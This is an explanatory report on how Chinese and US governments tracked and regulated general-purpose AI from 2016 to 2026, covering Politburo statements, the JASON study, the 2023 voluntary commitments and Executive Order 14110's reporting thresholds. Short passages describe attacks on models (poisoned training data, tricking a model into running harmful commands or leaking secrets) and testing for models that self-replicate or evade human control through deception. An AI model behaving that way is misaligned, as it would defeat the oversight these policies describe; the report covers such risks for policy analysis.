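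The Politburo holds these study sessions roughly every six weeks, according to translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It did not hold another on AI until April 2025. Leaders can discuss a subject in other meetings, but a gap of six and a half years does not suggest that AI dominated their attention.

In late April 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Politburo referred to general AI for the first time in a published account of a meeting. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, quotes the Chinese sentence:

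要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险。

In English, this says that China should attach importance to the development of general AI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. Translators render the Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* uses AGI, which makes the sentence sound like an official endorsement of human-level AI. If the term is translated as "general-purpose AI", the sentence could simply be about models like GPT-4.

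A state newspaper, the Economic Daily, quoted the sentence and defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity seem to describe more than a chatbot, but the definition doesn't compare the system with humans, as most definitions of AGI do. The Politburo may have meant AGI, but its sentence doesn't establish that.

Heide considers the sentence a clear change of policy, mainly because of what followed. Within weeks the city government of Beijing, where many of the country's leading AI companies are based, published two sets of measures for general AI. City officials called the need for computing power "urgent". They planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and give developers of large models priority. They also planned to gather training data and support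 research on reasoning and on AI that acts on its own.

### Was there a Chinese AGI programme before 2025?

Some influential Americans thought so. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar claim as early as 2017, and in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed an American AGI programme. The Chinese documents support two readings.

The State Council's 2017 AI plan can be read as making AGI a national aim. Its section on basic research refers to intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". In 2023 the Politburo endorsed general AI, and Beijing's officials began directing money and chips to the companies building it. By April 2025 Xi was calling for China to develop AI through its "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), which means concentrating the country's resources on a technology the leadership considers vital.

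On the other reading, Beijing ran a broad industrial policy in which general AI became one priority in 2023. The 2017 passage, one item among dozens, is about "hybrid" intelligence, in which people and machines work together, and the related research list puts a human "in the loop". Heide finds that this plan and the documents after it rarely mention general systems.

The hybrid reading does not fully fit, because a human working with a machine would hardly need to "approach" human intelligence. The drafters may have meant that the machine's part should reach that level, or they may have been careless. Either way, they attached no budget or deadline to the phrase.

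The 2025 wording is similarly ambiguous. In the official Chinese account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, Xi invokes the whole-nation system, but he also wants a focus on practical applications and innovation led by companies. He names high-end chips and basic software as the targets for concentrating forces.

A state AGI project like the Manhattan Project would presumably have had its own organisation and budget. The 2017 plan had an office and a megaproject, but both covered AI in general. The 2023 measures helped companies and institutes that were already building large models, and Beijing's officials were struggling to find them enough chips. The second reading therefore fits the public evidence better, at least up to the end of 2024. A secret programme might leave no trace in documents like these, but a claim that one existed would need other evidence.

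### How the state influences private labs

The government's most systematic control comes when a company wants to release a model. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator.

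The rules do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking them. The American reporting rule proposed in September 2024 had nearly the opposite emphasis. It would have required companies to report on the largest models during development, but did not address the political content of their output.

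Chinese officials had worries besides political content. In its 2023 measures, the Beijing government wanted independent non-profit groups to develop tests for models, and it encouraged research on making AI follow human intentions. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reports that Xi chaired a meeting at the end of May 2023 that called for stronger national security measures on AI, but also for protecting "political security". In the party's usage, political security means above all its own hold on power.

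Ding reported in 2018 that the central government was exploring two ways to gain more influence over large technology firms. One was party committees, which organise party members among the staff. The other was the "special management share", a small stake that gives the state rights well beyond its size, such as a seat on the board. Neither is evidence that officials choose a lab's research projects. Ding was writing about the big internet companies of the time, and newer labs may have quite different arrangements.

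Officials often have more rewards to offer a lab than threats to make. They can provide grants, data and scarce computing power, and a company that depends on these has good reason to follow official priorities. The government also depends on the companies. Creemers and colleagues observed in 2017 that private firms held the crucial data and could pay far more for the best researchers, and suggested that AI might increase the companies' political influence.

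After DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, the authorities reportedly began to restrict individual researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Keeping DeepSeek's engineers at home would make it harder for foreign companies to recruit them, or for foreign agencies to question them about how they trained the models. It would not protect the models themselves, because DeepSeek publishes their weights.

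### The 2026 dialogue with Washington

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the State Council's, which called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI, so the American name does not mean that the talks concern machines far beyond human ability.

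Both sides said the next exchange would take place by the end of November. In a speech that month, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use it to share good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. That would go further than China's 2023 rules if the tests covered dangerous abilities as well as political content. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent also said neither country should have illusions about their differences.

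Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

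The Chinese version was less specific. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment the NSCAI had wanted Washington to seek. The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions, but it is vaguer and rests mainly on Bessent's account.

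Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wanted to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He argued that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions a person must make. A human would still be involved, as the two leaders had agreed, but might do little more than approve the software's proposals.

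The dialogue has not ended the dispute over chips. Washington tightened its restrictions again in the days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. It is unclear whether their conversation counted as the exchange due in November. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

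## Did US agencies foresee general-purpose AI?

By 2016 at the latest, American security agencies knew that some researchers hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Officials and advisers who wrote publicly about AGI over the next five years mostly thought it was decades away. There is much less evidence that anyone in government was closely following the companies trying to build it.

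People often confuse three kinds of awareness: knowing the idea of advanced AI, knowing about the labs working on it, and expecting it to arrive fairly soon. An official in 2016 might have read about superintelligent machines without having heard of OpenAI. An analyst might have read every paper OpenAI published and still thought that AGI was a fantasy. Neither had much reason to act unless they also expected the technology fairly soon, so proof that officials knew the idea does not show that they foresaw its arrival.

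AGI also differs from general-purpose AI. GPT-3 and GPT-4 could do many tasks, but they fell well short of human ability at some of them. Someone could therefore be right that AGI was decades away and still fail to foresee such models.

### The White House report of October 2016

The Obama administration set out its view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published less than a month before the 2016 presidential election. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. Twenty departments and agencies had seats on the subcommittee that developed it, including the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The subcommittee's job included watching for "the arrival of important technology milestones" in AI.

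*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* defined General AI, or AGI, as a "notional future AI system" that would behave at least as intelligently as a person across all cognitive tasks. It referred to a "broad chasm" between this and Narrow AI, its term for the specialised AI that Tan Tieniu described to China's legislators two years later. Neither the report nor Tan had a category that clearly fit a system like GPT-3, which is much broader than a translation program but less capable than a person.

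In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer said it was "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years. The council's technology committee described a consensus among private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away, and agreed with it.

Some of the council's own evidence did not support this much confidence. The report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level General AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The letter's 20-year period ends in 2036, so those researchers could have agreed with the letter only if they placed nearly all of that probability between 2036 and 2040.

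The council had good reason to call the survey's figures highly uncertain. One review of 95 predictions made since 1950 found that most forecasters had expected General AI within 20 years. Another found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. But that second finding casts just as much doubt on a confident forecast that General AI will not arrive within 20 years.

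The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near to medium term were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. Working on existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the ability to deal with worse ones later, and the government could meanwhile fund research on the long-term risks.

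The argument is reasonable if officials can expect to know long in advance that General AI is coming. If a company might build it within a few years, a government would want some things that would otherwise be much less useful, such as advance notice of what the company plans to train. The committee's conclusion therefore depended on someone noticing when the forecast stopped being true.

### What would have counted as a warning?

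Officials asked researchers which milestones would show that General AI was getting closer. Some suggested systems that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that did all the routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested a single method that replaced several specialised ones. The specific technical challenge mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another much faster. The National Science and Technology Council gave the example of a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

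GPT-3 came fairly close to this milestone in 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but given a few examples, it could translate, answer questions or write poetry. The milestone was a good one, at least in hindsight.

The council recommended that its subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on progress towards the milestones, and that the government monitor AI in other countries. It also asked American companies to volunteer information about their progress, including whether any milestones were likely soon. Commercial labs regularly published their findings in 2016, but the council warned that monitoring could become more difficult if competition made the labs secretive.

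A new administration took office three months after the report came out, and it is unclear whether anyone kept the list of milestones up to date.

OpenAI had already been in touch with the White House by then. The administration had asked the public for comments on AI in June 2016 and received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces parts of several in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, which was then less than a year old, suggested public funding for research on systems that learn what their users want. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, a major defence contractor, thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Stephen Smith, who responded for the main professional society of AI researchers, said most of them were sceptical about superintelligence and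 that successes such as AlphaGo's had created a false impression of general intelligence.

A letter from OpenAI is evidence that officials had heard of the company, but not that they followed its work.

President Obama knew of the idea too. In a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes, he said it was prudent to have benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He talked about a timescale of "three decades, five decades", if it ever came. He had spoken to people like Elon Musk, he said, who had co-founded OpenAI the year before. But he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats.

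### What JASON told the Pentagon

In January 2017 the Pentagon received a more technical assessment, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, from JASON, a panel of outside scientists who advise the government, often on defence. The Pentagon's research office had asked for the study, and its officials were more enthusiastic about AGI than the scientists were. The officials wrote that robots and software agents coped badly with unpredictable surroundings, and that to build better ones the Pentagon "must develop the science base" for AGI.

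The office put four questions to the panel:

| The Pentagon's question, in brief | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs that a machine would need to acquire knowledge in general? | Generally no, because progress is still specific to each field |
| Can they create elements of general reasoning and planning for open, uncertain situations? | Self-driving cars show some progress, but it does not come from elements of general intelligence |
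| Do they understand human social thinking well enough to build systems that users trust and that can represent users' goals? | No on trust; considerable potential on goals |
| Can anyone verify that such systems will do what people want? | Methods for checking this are immature |

The scientists saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and they gave no date for one. They concluded that AGI was at most a small part of what mattered to the Pentagon and that nothing in Robert Work's Third Offset depended on it. They recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI research "modest" and put significant money into AI that helps people do their jobs. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could threaten humanity, but the panel wrote that most computer scientists considered such claims "at best uninformed".

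JASON based part of its reasoning on the history of games. In 1997 *The New York Times* suggested that a computer beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo did so in 2016 by combining neural networks, trial-and-error learning and an enormous search through possible moves, without any breakthrough in general machine thinking. JASON concluded that successes in AI keep shifting the boundary between ordinary AI and AGI.

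This was a fair point about Go, but experts could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost any result. If they reclassify each new ability as ordinary AI as soon as a machine acquires it, no milestone can serve as a warning.

The panel is less dismissive in its more technical pages. One passage discusses a photograph of a street musician. The systems of 2016 could identify the accordion, but they could not discuss whether a passer-by was going to put money in the musician's tip bag. The scientists thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could discuss this plausibly, given a large enough collection of data on human activities. They were considering whether more data could produce something that looked like common sense without a new theory of intelligence.

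JASON also advised the Pentagon to take image-recognition networks that others had already trained and retrain only the last few layers on military pictures, because this would save work. The technique is called transfer learning, and the White House's informants had listed it as a possible sign that General AI was approaching. OpenAI later used the same basic approach for its language models, training one large network and then adapting it. When the panel heard its briefings in mid-2016, it would have been hard to predict from the available research that this would work so well for language. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, until June 2017.

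JASON also understood why a few companies might come to dominate, finding that cutting-edge research was increasingly possible only for large organisations with big datasets and "large farms of GPUs", the chips used for training. Yet only one of the 17 people who briefed the panel, Peter Norvig of Google, came from a company. None came from OpenAI or DeepMind, the two best-known labs openly trying to build AGI.

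The same list is good evidence that people in government were interested in the idea. Seven of the 17 briefings had general or human-level intelligence in their titles, including one by a senior scientist at the Air Force Research Laboratory and one by an official at the National Science Foundation.

Someone who read only a summary could easily have come away with a firmer view than the panel's. That month, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, told its readers that sentient machines were "still somewhere far over the horizon" and might always remain fiction, but it did not mention the tip bag.

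### How officials reacted to the models

Official reactions to particular models are hard to find, and the clearest one concerns GPT-3. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's final report of March 2021, says that "five years ago, few would have predicted" the recent breakthroughs in language, which had produced systems whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's. A footnote cites OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Five years earlier, in 2016, the White House was writing its report and JASON was hearing its briefings.

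Commissioners from Google and Microsoft put their names to that sentence, so the surprise was not confined to people in government.

The commissioners were impressed by the quality of GPT-3's writing but seem to have given less thought to the range of tasks it could attempt. In another footnote of the same chapter, they listed the limits of machine learning, including that developers train systems for narrow tasks and the systems fail to generalise to related problems. The main result of the GPT-3 paper, however, was that a single model could attempt many tasks without separate training for each.

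The commissioners' view of AGI was cautious. The published chapter describes existing AI as having "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities. In a draft from early 2021, the commissioners went further and judged that breakthroughs towards more general AI were decades away and in no way guaranteed. They expected general AI to have an enormous effect on the economy and security if it ever came, and wanted the United States to study it and work towards it. Their advice was bolder than JASON's, although the two groups had similar expectations about timing.

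The draft also acknowledged that some developers were pursuing more general AI. For details, it cited two popular web articles about companies working on AGI, one with OpenAI in its title. The commission's staff had noticed these companies, but two popular articles are weak sourcing for a national security commission.

The public record shows that US officials had contact with OpenAI around the time of GPT-2, but it contains little about what they thought of the model. OpenAI at first withheld the full version in 2019 because it feared misuse. That June its policy director, Jack Clark, testified before the House Intelligence Committee, but the hearing was about deepfakes and other faked media, which lawmakers treated as a disinformation problem. The record contains even less about what officials thought of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023.

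By 2024, AI labs and US officials were in closer contact. In August, The Information reported that OpenAI had demonstrated Strawberry, the reasoning model it released in September as o1, to American national security officials. The demonstration gave them an early look at a new training method, but it doesn't show whether they came to expect AGI any sooner.

### Altman and the Chinese "Manhattan Project"

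In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It suggests that American intelligence officials were talking to OpenAI as early as 2017. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which retells the story, says that Altman repeatedly told officials, beginning that year, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things."

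An official who looked into the claim found no evidence of a Chinese project, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, attributes the finding to intelligence agencies in general. An agency's considered assessment would be much stronger evidence than one person's inquiries, and it is not public how thorough either was. The finding is consistent with China's 2017 AI plan, which set no budget or deadline for human-level AI.

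The story also warrants some care because its main source about the inquiry is unnamed and the article as a whole is critical of Altman. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), the reporters drew on memos that OpenAI staff had compiled about alleged deceptions. Two of those staff members, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, later founded competing companies. The memos may well be accurate, but they are evidence about Altman's conduct inside OpenAI, not about what he told intelligence officials. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the article's wider subject, including how Altman promotes OpenAI to regulators and world leaders.

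If the account is right, intelligence officials met the head of a lab that was about two years old, was trying to build AGI, and had no major commercial product. At least one of them took his claim seriously enough to check it. But they reportedly came away sceptical, and nothing in the story suggests that they expected AGI soon.

It also shows a weakness in the White House's idea that industry would keep the government informed. The official had to judge the warning without being able to trust the person who gave it. A lab knows more about AI than most officials do, but it may also want government money and can exaggerate a rival's progress to get it.

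The same investigation describes what OpenAI's executives called the "countries plan", under which the company would have played world leaders against one another. One junior researcher remembered thinking at a meeting about the plan that it was completely insane. The company dropped it months later, after some employees threatened to quit. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, said that losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the objection that the plan might start a war between great powers.

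OpenAI disputes this description. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes part of the company's reply, which said the discussions were about possible frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations". *The New Yorker* says it reviewed documents from the time showing that the plan was real and popular with executives. Both accounts could be partly true, since a plan that begins with competition between governments might be meant to end in an agreement. The plan is evidence of how OpenAI thought about governments, but it does not show that any government knew about it.

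### Was Washington asleep?

Critics sometimes say that Washington was asleep until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Here is how the main pieces of evidence bear on that:

| Evidence | Knew the idea of AGI? | Followed the companies? | When did they expect AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Yes | Asked industry for updates | At least decades away |
| President Obama, 2016 | Yes | Had spoken to Musk | Perhaps 30 to 50 years, if ever |
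| JASON, 2017 | Yes | One briefing from Google | No date, but no sign of a revolution |
| Altman's meetings, from 2017 | Yes | Direct contact with OpenAI | Unknown |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | Yes | Cited the GPT-3 paper | Decades away, in a draft |
| Demonstration of o1, 2024 | Very likely | Direct contact with OpenAI | Unknown |

The first column shows that some US agencies had at least considered general-purpose AI. Six years before ChatGPT, the CIA and the NSA belonged to a body whose report defined AGI and listed signs that it was approaching.

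Officials mostly believed what AI researchers told them about how soon advanced AI would arrive, and blaming them for that would be harsh. Most researchers doubted that superintelligence was coming soon, and the few who predicted otherwise belonged to a field with a long record of excessive optimism. An official who ignored the majority in 2016 and spent billions on AGI would have been gambling heavily with public money.

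A fairer criticism is that officials had no reliable way to notice when the experts' view became outdated. The White House report proposed tracking milestones and reporting regularly to senior officials, but there is little public evidence that this worked. The transfer-learning milestone was largely met by 2020, yet in 2021 the commissioners still wrote as though narrowness were a basic limit of machine learning.

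The hardest part of the charge to judge is whether agencies were following the companies. The published documents contain very little sustained discussion of OpenAI or DeepMind before 2022, even though JASON had correctly concluded that only large organisations could stay at the frontier. But intelligence agencies do not normally publish their notes on companies, so the lack of public evidence is a weaker sign of inattention for them than it would be for the Commerce Department.

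### Was there a secret AGI programme?

Others claim the opposite, that the military or the intelligence agencies had been building AGI in secret. They usually argue that the first country to build AGI might gain an extreme advantage, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, so it would be naive to think that the Pentagon had ignored it. They add that the Manhattan Project employed over a hundred thousand people, yet few members of Congress knew its purpose.

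Several things count against the existence of such a programme, and the argument for it shows only that a government might want one and that large secrets are sometimes possible. Leading AI researchers mostly kept working at companies and universities, where their colleagues could see them, whereas many leading physicists disappeared from public view during the Second World War. Private companies owned most of the specialised computing power in the United States. In October 2024 the Biden administration was still telling intelligence agencies to plan facilities that could run frontier models, which would be odd if an agency had already built something better.

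The Pentagon's questions to JASON also suggest that it had no advanced AGI project. A department with such a project would hardly need to ask whether the basic breakthroughs had happened, or accept advice to keep its AGI research modest. This evidence is not conclusive, because JASON heard only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and learned nothing about the Pentagon's development programmes. The officials who ordered the study might also not have known about a tightly restricted project elsewhere in the department.

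Public spending figures are also of limited help because they leave out classified work. The National Science and Technology Council put unclassified federal spending on AI-related research at about \$1.1 billion in 2015. The classified total is not public, and neither are any intelligence assessments of AGI from these years or any reports that agencies may have gathered on foreign labs. Some analysts may have expected much faster progress than the published documents predicted, and outsiders cannot tell whether their superiors listened.

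A few dozen researchers in a classified laboratory could have worked on general AI for years without anyone outside noticing. A project to match OpenAI or Google by 2024 would have been much harder to hide, because it would have needed tens of thousands of advanced chips, a large supply of electricity and many of the engineers those companies were competing to hire.

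## What did governments do in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared?

In 2023 the American and British governments began to deal directly with the companies that built general-purpose AI. In January the Pentagon addressed an older concern by updating its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as Clark notes in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and officials could now try out a system that wrote essays and computer programs on request. By the end of October, President Biden had ordered private developers to tell the government which large models they planned to train.

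### Four chief executives at the White House

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, had invited them to discuss the risks of "current and near-term AI development", according to Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023). President Biden dropped by and told them to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

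The White House (2023) lists ten officials who took part in its meeting with AI companies, including the commerce secretary and the president's chief of staff. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was the only one whose main job was national security, and nobody came from the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The meeting is good evidence that the president's staff took the companies seriously, but it doesn't show much about the security agencies.

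The group discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how anyone could check that the systems were safe, and how to protect them from attackers. In May the chief executives promised only to keep talking to the administration. Biden's order that October addressed all three subjects.

### What the companies promised in July

The administration got something more specific on 21 July, when seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The companies were the four from the May meeting, plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a chatbot start-up. The commitments included "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model or try to make it do harm so that the developer can find its weaknesses before others do.

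According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would have both their own staff and outsiders test their models. The testers would look closely at whether a model made it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. The companies also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous abilities with governments and one another.

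The companies also committed to restrict unreleased model weights to employees who needed them for their work, and to set up programmes to detect insiders who might steal or leak them. Because this applied only to unreleased weights, companies could still publish models, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days earlier.

The commitments on testing and security also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore sign without changing how it ran its existing chatbot.

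Eight more companies joined the commitments on 12 September, including the chip designer Nvidia and Palantir, a data analysis company with large defence contracts. In its announcement, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action". The companies had agreed to keep to them until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but the text included no penalty for breaking them and assigned no official to check compliance.

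### The NSA's AI Security Center

On 28 September, General Paul Nakasone, the director of the NSA, announced that the agency was setting up an AI Security Center. He placed it in the part of the NSA that already worked with private industry on cybersecurity. An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem, according to the Associated Press's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

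Nakasone described AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". For example, an attacker might plant false examples in a model's training data, trick the finished model into running a harmful command, or get it to reveal secrets from documents it has read.

Much of the centre's work concerned the government's own use of AI. It would develop tests and good practice for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the companies that supply them with weapons and equipment. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Nakasone also wanted the centre to help industry in general understand threats to its intellectual property. The NSA spies on the foreign governments that might try to steal from AI companies, so it could offer those companies help that an ordinary security contractor couldn't.

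The announcement shows that by the autumn of 2023 the NSA's leaders considered the theft of AI models a serious threat. It is weaker evidence of a large new effort, because the centre brought together work the agency was already doing. Published reports of the speech by Nakasone, who joined OpenAI's board the following year, include no budget or staff numbers.

### Why a law from the Korean War?

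Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered subjects including workers' rights and healthcare. The most important part for the frontier labs was section 4.2, on reporting. Biden based that section on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in 1950 to keep the armed forces supplied during the Korean War. According to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), President Trump used the same law during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase the production of critical supplies and control exports of medical goods.

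The Act also lets the president demand information from companies, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Biden relied on this power, so he did not need a new law from Congress.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained the reasoning in the Federal Register (2024) almost a year later. Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI, and the bureau expected them to need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. Officials therefore had to know which companies were building such models, and whether the models were reliable and well protected. They also had to know what the models could do in an enemy's hands, so that the defence industry could prepare.

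Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to help the government obtain supplies, not to regulate software. The objection has some merit, since whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon is not mainly a question of supply. But the Act explicitly allows compulsory surveys of industry, and the bureau had run them for years in other sectors. A survey of AI developers fits that power fairly well. Permanent reporting on safety tests is harder to justify under it, and it is uncertain how a court would have ruled.

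### What developers had to report

Biden's order applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to develop one. "Dual-use" usually refers to technology with both civilian and military uses. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines such a model as one that:

- learned from broad data, generally without people labelling the examples;
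- has at least tens of billions of weights;
- works in a wide range of situations;
- performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such risks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing its dangerous abilities.

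The companies had to report on their training, their weights and their tests. The table compares this with the July commitments.

| Subject | Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No duty to disclose plans | Report current and planned training, and how the company protects it from sophisticated attackers |
| Weights | Protect unreleased weights and watch for insider threats | Report who owns and holds the weights, and how the company protects them |
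| Tests | Carry out internal and external red-teaming, and publish a report when a major model comes out | Give the government the results of red-teaming, and describe what the company did to make the model safer |
| Force | None | Legal duty under the Defense Production Act |

In July the companies had promised to test and protect their models, but nobody could make them do so. Section 4.2 of the order required them to give information to the government, but it did not set a minimum security standard or require any particular test. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. Companies also did not need permission to train or release a model.

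The government's standards institute was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, developers had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Three of the four resembled items on the July list, so officials were asking for results from tests the leading companies had already promised to run.

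### Who was the threshold meant to catch?

The order's definition depends on what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain until the model has been trained. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to use training compute as the test until it had worked out a better one. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model could be dangerous in that field.

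Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the general limit. Its estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is about 4.6 × 10²⁶, more than four times the limit.

The rule of six operations per weight per token gives an idea of what it would take to reach 10²⁶. A model with 405 billion weights, like the largest Llama 3.1, would need about 41 trillion tokens of training text:

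10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³

Meta used roughly 15.6 trillion training tokens. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in September 2024 that the reporting threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Officials were evidently aiming at the few companies that could afford to train something larger, and universities and small start-ups had nothing to report.

Biden's order required companies to report some of the information that the Obama White House had asked them to volunteer. This was sensible for a government that wanted early warning, because officials would receive the information before the model existed. For example, xAI must have done much of the training for Grok-3 while the order was still in force, and would have had to report its plans before training began.

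Biden also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast enough links to one another, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. Training runs reach perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic.

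Biden's order didn't specify which kind of operation to count, which affects how many chips would reach its limit. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so a cluster of about 100,000 would reach the limit. If 8-bit operations are counted instead, 50,000 would be enough, because the chip performs twice as many of them a second. The 2022 export rules had avoided this problem by adjusting for the number of bits in each operation.

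A more serious weakness is that training compute is a poor indicator of how well a company uses it, as DeepSeek's cheaply trained models showed. It also leaves out the computing that a model like o1 does to answer each question. The order let the Commerce Department change the threshold, in consultation with the defence, energy and state departments and the director of national intelligence. But to catch efficient models, the department would have had to lower the threshold a long way, which would also have caught many harmless ones.

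The reporting duty largely did not cover Chinese labs. Biden used a different law, on economic emergencies, to monitor foreign developers who rented American computers. He told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines. The rule targeted a gap in the export controls, because a Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips may still be able to rent them in another country.

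### What did the government receive?

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting information from developers. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the administration had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results.

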